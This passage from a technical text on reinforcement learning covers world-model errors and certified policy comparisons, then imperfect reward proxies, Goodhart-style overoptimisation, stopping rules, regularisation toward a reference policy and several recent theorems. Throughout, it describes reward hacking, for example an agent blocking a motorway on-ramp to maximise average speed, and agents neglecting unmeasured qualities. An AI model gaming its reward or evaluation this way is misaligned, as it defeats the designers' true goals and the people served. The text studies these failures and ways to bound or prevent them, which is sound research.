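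If the one-step error is the same number for every state, action and policy, it cancels completely when two policies are compared, because all policies have the same total visit count. If it varies between states and actions but not between policies, it cancels to the extent that the two policies visit the same state-action pairs.

The weaker of the two robot models in *PrimeSim* misranks the three best control programs because it underrates the best one the most. The programs actually succeed 79%, 82% and 85% of the time, and the model underrates them by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. It therefore predicts 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which puts the best program last of the three. If it had underrated all three by 18.3 points, its average error would have been larger, but it would have ranked them correctly.

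### The 45-policy study

Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies for each simulated robot, the cheetah and the walker, using three learning algorithms, each run with three random seeds and saved at five stages. The model's rankings correlated strongly with the true ones for both robots, but its errors cancelled to different degrees. When two policies came from the same run, the error in the predicted gap between them was about 67% of their separate errors combined for the cheetah, and only 11% for the walker.

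Choosing the best policy was harder than the correlations suggest. Picking the walker policy with the highest predicted value led to a loss of 4.7% on a normalised scale with 8 candidates, rising to 8.3% with 32. A larger pool offers more chances for an overrated policy to come first. The loss for the cheetah stayed tiny.

The researchers then checked the model's choices with trials in the actual task environment. Each trial ran two policies from the same starting conditions and measured the model's error on both. The policies soon followed different paths, and the correlations between their errors were only 0.007 and 0.090. The researchers had hoped that the errors would rise and fall together, which would have let them determine the difference from a few trials. With eight trials, they could certify 13.2% of decisions for the cheetah and none for the walker.

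The method was safe but rarely reached a decision, largely because its confidence intervals were so wide. With 32 candidates, eight trials and 95% confidence, its formula gives a margin of about 1.8 times the largest difference in errors that any single trial could show.

The model also mispredicted some of the damage from further training inside it. Of the ten policies retrained for each robot, it ranked the versions before and after this training in the wrong order for 30% of the cheetah policies and 20% of the walker policies. One cheetah policy lost more than half its real return while its predicted return rose slightly. Checks with two or four trials detected none of these reversals, and checks with eight trials detected two-thirds of the cheetah reversals and none of the walker ones.

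These percentages come from one group of three policies and another of two. The study covers two tasks with one episode length, and its "real" environment was a physics simulator. It shows that errors can cancel well enough for a good ranking, but not how often they do so for physical robots or video models.

### Certifying a single comparison

We can ask whether a model is accurate enough for one decision rather than accurate in general. If the aim is only to pick the best candidate, *Predict the Reward, Not the World (2026)* requires every prediction to be off by less than half of the best candidate's true lead over the runner-up. The paper splits a simulator's error into the drift of its predicted states and the error in scoring them. A model that predicts the value directly avoids the drift, though its predictions may be less accurate.

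Zhu and colleagues compare a proposed policy with a reference policy that the agent would otherwise follow. The agent switches only if

predicted gain − bound on the model's error − allowance for sampling error > 0.

Suppose the model's error on the gain is at most 2 and the sampling allowance is 0.5. A predicted gain of 3 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. A predicted gain of 2 does not guarantee an improvement, although the proposal might still be one, so the agent keeps the reference policy and may collect more data about the model. An agent that replans at every step can apply the test in each state, comparing a new action with the reference action and assuming it follows the reference policy afterwards. Its expected return is then at least that of the reference policy.

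The error bound should apply to the difference in value between the two policies, not to each policy separately. Suppose the proposed policy is worth between 4 and 6, depending on the true dynamics, and the reference policy is always worth exactly 1 less. Comparing the proposed policy's worst case (4) with the reference's best case (5) would reject the proposed policy, even though it is better in every case. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret (2016)* identified this problem and proposed judging a new policy by its regret relative to the reference.

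One of the two main ways to obtain a bound is to measure the model's errors on past comparisons whose true outcomes are available. With 99 such comparisons, the 95th smallest error serves as the bound, and the error on a new comparison of the same kind exceeds it at most 5% of the time. This rate is an average over all proposals, including those the agent rejects, so it can be much higher among those the agent accepts. If the agent accepts only one proposal in ten, up to half of the accepted ones could be harmful. The past comparisons also stop being representative if the model changes or the agent starts choosing its proposals differently.

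The other way is to sample the transitions themselves, which covers every policy at once, even policies chosen after seeing the data. This can require many samples. In a process with two states and two actions, the formula of Zhu and colleagues requires about 36,000 samples of each state-action pair to guarantee with 95% confidence that a model built from the observed frequencies has a δ of at most 0.01.

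Close comparisons require many real trials under any method. In the earlier example, an action succeeds either 49% or 51% of the time, and the alternative succeeds half the time. A rule that accepts the action at least 95% of the time when it is better, and at most 5% of the time when it is worse, needs more than 1,650 real trials. Halving the difference roughly quadruples that number. Ma and Zhao prove more generally that certifying a model's answer to one close comparison takes as many real trials as settling the comparison directly. A model therefore reduces the number of trials only if the same evidence can support many decisions.

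Zhu and colleagues needed 664 real queries to support 200 decisions when the decisions shared one set of samples, compared with 350,400 when they tested each decision separately. In small simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, their acceptance rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 requests. They also tried a calibrated version of the rule with language models on three sets of tool-use tasks. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 63% of tasks on its own, 51% when it accepted every revision that a world model proposed, and 92% when it accepted only the revisions that passed the test.

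Ma and Zhao also suggest testing the selection procedure instead of individual comparisons. They repeatedly draw a pool of candidates, use the model to select one, and test only that winner. If 59 winners in a row meet the required standard, we can be 95% confident that the procedure fails less than 5% of the time. Random checks of the whole candidate population would need many more tests, because selection favors the rare candidates that the model overrates. The result applies only to that model and that way of drawing candidates, so a retrained model needs a new test.

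## Imperfect reward proxies under limited optimisation and wider options

The exact theorems show that an inexact reward proxy reverses the order of some policies, but not that training will reach those policies or that the reversal will reduce the true value by much. Suppose training uses the faulty proxy of the two-state process, which omits the reward of 4, and starts from the policy that tosses a coin at every step. If training always changes the visit counts in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest, the true value first rises from 3 to 4. It then falls to 3.5 as training approaches π₁₁, the proxy's best policy, so training still improves on the starting policy, but by less than if it had stopped earlier.

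### When to stop

This rise and fall is an instance of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. Karwowski and colleagues explain it by the shape of the region that visit counts fill. Inside the region, training can move straight in the proxy's steepest direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true value's steepest direction, the true value rises too. At the edge of the region, some count has reached zero, so training has to turn and follow the edge, where the true value may fall. In the example, the path meets the edge on which the agent never stays in state 0. Training then follows this edge towards π₁₁ to raise the proxy value, which lowers the true value because that rises towards π₁₀, at the other end.

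To know when to stop, a designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the two steepest directions. (Karwowski and colleagues measure it in the full space of visit counts, where it is 56 degrees for the faulty proxy. On the kite, which shows only two of the four counts, it is 34.) Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's steepest direction. Some true reward within the limit makes that step a loss exactly when φ + θ is more than 90 degrees. The proxy gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so the condition is

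proxy gain / distance moved < G · sin θ,

where G is the proxy gain per unit of distance in the steepest direction. Training should stop before the first such step.

For the faulty proxy, G is 0.45. The gain per unit of distance is also 0.45 until the path meets the edge, then drops to 0.27. With θ at 56 degrees, G · sin θ is 0.37, so training stops at the edge, where the true value is 4. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was below 36 degrees would continue training to π₁₁.

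Stopping early as a precaution can also reduce the true value reached. The proxy with rewards 0, 3, 2 and 1 is only 10 degrees from the true reward, and training on it from the same start ends at the best policy, π₁₀, which has a true value of 5. A designer who knows only that the angle is at most 30 degrees would stop at a true value of 4.63.

In 2023 tests on small simulated environments, the true value fell at some point in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The proxies in these tests were blends of randomly drawn rewards, so 19.3% is not an estimate for proxies that people design.

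### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start with a designer who imagines ordinary behaviour and picks a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. Among ordinary drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But an agent that optimises average speed can block a motorway's on-ramp, so that traffic already on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

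They therefore call a reward function a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true value than the reference policy.

Their theorem limits the damage by how far the visit counts move. Let f be a policy's visit counts divided by their total, and let

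χ² = Σ (f under π − f under the reference)² / (f under the reference), summed over all pairs.

Let Δ and Δ̃ be the true and proxy gains in average reward per step from switching from the reference policy to π. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. If π takes no action in any state where the reference policy never takes it, then

Δ/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ Δ̃/σ̃ − √((1−r²)·χ²) ].

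The proof has four steps.

1. Shift and rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Call them Z and Z̃.
2. The difference Z̃ − rZ is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Under the reference policy it has mean 0 and variance 1−r².
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to π can raise the average of this part by at most √((1−r²)·χ²).
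4. The rest of the proxy gain must be r times the true gain, and dividing by r gives the bound.

If the reference is the coin-tossing policy and the proxy has rewards 0, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is 0.89 and χ² for π₁₀ is 1. In terms of total value, the theorem guarantees that switching to π₁₀ gains at least 1.5, and the actual gain is 2.

The correlation is a poor guide to ranking because potential shaping changes it. The proxy (−1, 1, 4, 2) gives every policy its true value, yet its correlation with the true reward under the coin-tossing policy is only 0.09. A designer can avoid this by first removing shaping from both rewards, which raises the correlation to 1 for this proxy and from −0.33 to 0.56 (the cosine of 56 degrees) for the faulty proxy. The theorem still applies because shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount.

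Maximising the bound may also fail to guarantee any gain, although it still prevents harm. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a process in which some policy improves both rewards but the right-hand side of the bound is never positive.

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities rather than in visit counts. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ greatly over many steps. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 and a 0.01% chance per step of entering an inescapable trap spends about 9% of its discounted time there. If the chance rises to 1%, it spends about 91%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action probabilities alone, however it is scaled, cannot rule out a loss of true value in every process.

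Their 2024 experiments compared the two penalties. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

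The penalty on visit counts beat the reference policy in all three tasks, though in the pandemic task it achieved little of the possible improvement. These results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward would not know which strength that is.

### Small average errors

Developers often judge a learned reward by its average error on data from a reference policy, but this average can be small even when the error is large on something the policy rarely does. Suppose the data come from an agent that leaves state 0 with probability 0.01 and never leaves state 1. The faulty proxy is wrong only about moving from state 0 to state 1, which makes up about 0.5% of the discounted steps, so its average error is 0.02. Optimising the proxy still leads to π₁₁, which is worth 1.5 less than the best policy. As the agent leaves state 0 less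 often, the average error approaches zero, but the loss remains 1.5. Fluri and colleagues call this an error–regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, where regret is the value lost by not following the best policy.

Full coverage does limit the loss. If every state-action pair makes up at least a share c of the data and the average error is ε, the error on any one pair is at most ε/c. Every policy's value is then off by at most ε/[c(1−γ)], and choosing the policy that the proxy ranks highest loses at most twice that. The coin-tossing policy visits all four pairs equally, so c is 1/4, and an average error of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.16. But with a million pairs, c is at most one in a million, and the same average error guarantees almost nothing.

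Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give an example with two trains and two railway switches. The four switch settings have true values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. A proxy could match the first three values but give the crash a value of 1. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a random check would almost never find the one that the proxy gets wrong. They also prove a similar result for outcomes that vary continuously, where some permitted proxy has its only peak at the worst outcome, however small the permitted error and however rarely the proxy may exceed it.

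The proof constructs the proxy by adding a thin spike to the true value function at its lowest point. Cross and colleagues concede that such a proxy is not very natural and that they show only that it exists, not that training is likely to produce it. Limiting how steeply values can change rules out the thinnest spikes, but this helps mainly when outcomes have few dimensions. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and neither function changes by more than 10 per unit of distance. A proxy that gives the worst outcome a value of 1 must then be wrong by more than 0.1 everywhere within 0.045 of that outcome. That region covers at least 4.5% of all outcomes in one dimension, but less than a ten-trillionth of them in ten dimensions.

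### Repairing the proxy

Later work has tried to correct the proxy itself. In October 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed training a policy on the current proxy, showing people its behaviour alongside that of a reference policy, and asking which is better. The method uses their answers to learn a correction, adds it to the proxy, and repeats the process.

Many corrections can explain the same answer. When people agree with the original proxy about a pair of examples, the method favours corrections that stay near zero on both. When they disagree, it favours lowering the reward of the worse example over raising that of the better one. This suits proxies that overrate bad behaviour, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe most known cases of reward hacking involve such proxies. The method weakens these preferences as training proceeds, in case the assumption is wrong.

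The faulty proxy makes the opposite mistake of underrating a good action. Suppose the reference policy is π₁₀. People prefer it to π₁₁, and the method might respond by lowering the reward for staying in state 1 from 1 to 0. The proxy's best policy is then π₁₀, which is correct, but a repair like this can also put lower-ranked policies in the wrong order. Here, the repaired proxy ranks π₀₀ above π₁₁, although their true values are 0.5 and 3.5 and the original faulty proxy ordered them correctly.

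The choice of reference policy also matters. If the reference is the coin-tossing policy, people judging average results agree with the proxy that π₁₁ is better than the reference, so their judgments don't show that π₁₀ would be better still. In such cases, the method can compare the two plausible policies that differ most. On simulated tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. A program generated the preferences from the Bradley–Terry model, so the experiments did not test the method on mistakes that people actually make.

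### Omitted attributes and wrong trade-offs

Adding options can raise or lower the loss from choosing the proxy's best policy. Choosing by the faulty proxy loses nothing if the only options are π₀₁ and π₁₁, but it loses 1.5 once π₁₀ is also available. Adding a policy that ranks first under both rewards would remove the loss again. Several papers study when adding options makes the loss severe.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat value as a function of several attributes of the world, and give conditions under which every proxy that omits one of them is catastrophic. For example, suppose an agent divides 10 units of a resource between attributes a and k. The true value is √a + k, and the proxy is √a. The best division has a true value of 10.25, but maximising the proxy puts all 10 units into a, which gives a true value of 3.16.

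Now suppose the agent can also convert existing k into a, which makes k negative. If it can convert 6 units, the proxy's best choice has a true value of −2. If it can convert 90, the true value is −80. The proxy is the same in all three cases, and its error does more harm only because the agent has more ways to exploit it. The argument therefore depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall and whether sacrificing it raises the proxy's value, so an attribute that the agent can't convert into anything is safe to omit.

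Cross and colleagues cite an objection by Neth (2026) that a proxy may include every attribute and still be too simple. They study proxies that, like the true value, rise with every attribute, but trade the attributes off at different rates. Their theorem assumes that the possible combinations of attributes are bounded. The Pareto frontier is the set of combinations from which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. The theorem shows that some such proxy drives the true value to a level η or below, however the agent optimises, if and only if some point on this frontier has a true value of at most η.

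The faulty proxy is of this kind. The true value, 1 + 5x − y, rewards switches from state 0 to state 1 five times as much as it penalises switches back. The faulty proxy, 1 + x − y, weights the two equally. The frontier is the edge of the kite from π₁₁ to π₁₀, where true values run from 3.5 to 5. No proxy that rises with both attributes can therefore lead to a true value below 3.5, and the faulty proxy leads to exactly 3.5. For a designer who wants both kinds of switches, the frontier is the single point π₁₀, so wrong trade-offs do no harm.

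Wider options can lengthen the frontier. In a restaurant where an agent chooses ingredients, cheaper ones allow more meals but satisfy customers less. One possible proxy rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but is highest where satisfaction is completely sacrificed. The theorem lets us choose the proxy after seeing the frontier, and the proof may need a specially curved function to give the worst point the highest score. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a proxy learned from data is to have that shape.

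### More qualities than tests

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an agent that divides limited effort among N qualities of its work. An evaluation measures only K of them. Effort on each quality has diminishing returns. The agent gives each measured quality a weight of λr + (1−λ)w, where w is its true weight and r is its weight in the evaluation. Each unmeasured quality gets only (1−λ)w. They prove that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than the designer wants.

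The loss of value can be small. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation covers only one, and effort e on either quality produces value √e. With r = w = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated quality instead of 50%, and loses 5% of the possible value. With λ = 0.9, it loses 23%.

The weights also assume that an unmeasured quality has no effect on the score. But a single score can reflect many qualities at once, and its usefulness depends on whether it weights them correctly. The true value of a policy, for example, is a single number, and an agent optimising it would divide its effort perfectly. This is a counterexample to Wang and Huang's argument that a single overall score must miss most of the quality of complex work because it has only one dimension.

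Their second result concerns agents with T tools. Because tools interact, they assume that the number of qualities grows at least in proportion to T². If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. They conclude that the distortion eventually exceeds any earlier level, but this doesn't follow from the falling share.

The table shows why. It keeps the value of effort at √e, λ at 0.5 and every true weight at 1. Each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality, and the evaluation covers five qualities per tool. In the first loss column, each measured quality has an evaluation weight of 1. In the second, the evaluation weights add up to N, so each measured quality carries more weight when fewer are measured.

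| Tools | Qualities | Share covered | Loss, fixed weight per quality | Loss, fixed total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 465 | 32% | 5.7% | 19% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

If the weight per quality is fixed, the relative loss eventually shrinks because the evaluation distorts too few qualities to matter, but if the total weight is fixed, the loss keeps growing. Adding tools is therefore dangerous if training applies the same pressure to a shrinking share of the work, and the axioms do not determine whether it does.

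### More outcomes than instructions

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe. In their example, an untrained robot acting at random falls over and does little harm, but a highly capable robot optimising a random reward rearranges the world to suit that reward, which is likely to be disastrous. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v, which lies between the performance of these two robots.

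In their model, true rewards lie between −1 and 1, the agent knows its environment perfectly, and the designer fixes the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. Let p be the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. Let u be the average true reward from optimising an uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. A proxy that stays above the threshold must contain at least

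(1/p) · [ v·log₂(v/u) + (1−v)·log₂((1−v)/(1−u)) ]

bits of information about the true reward.

The factor 1/p comes from the need for contingency plans. In a simplified version, the outcomes fall into 1/p groups, and only one group will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so in most groups the outcome that the proxy ranks highest has to be good. The expression in square brackets is the average information needed per group. By assumption, learning about one group reveals nothing about the others.

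The amount of information required depends heavily on p. If v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, each group needs 2.3 bits. The total is then about 290 kilobytes if p is one in a million, less than many photographs, and about 290 terabytes if p is one in 10¹⁵. Marklund and colleagues expect p to be tiny because an outcome is a whole sequence of future events, and any exact sequence is very unlikely to be attainable.

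The weak point is the assumption that rewards are independent, which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. People's preferences follow patterns, so a rule such as "avoid blackouts" determines the rewards of many sequences of events at once. A second theorem allows outcomes within a known group to share a reward, and replaces p with the chance of reaching any member of the group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance is just as small, but their argument depends on all members of a group being attainable in the same circumstances. If different members are attainable in different circumstances, one rule covers many contingencies, and the proxy needs much less information.

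They also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent is penalised for departing from a baseline. The baseline consists of the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its goal. If some of these policies are sometimes better than others in practice, then for any positive limit on information, some proxy within the limit beats the baseline when combined with a penalty of the right strength. The theorem does not specify the strength of the penalty or the size of the gain, so a designer would still have to find both by measuring true performance.
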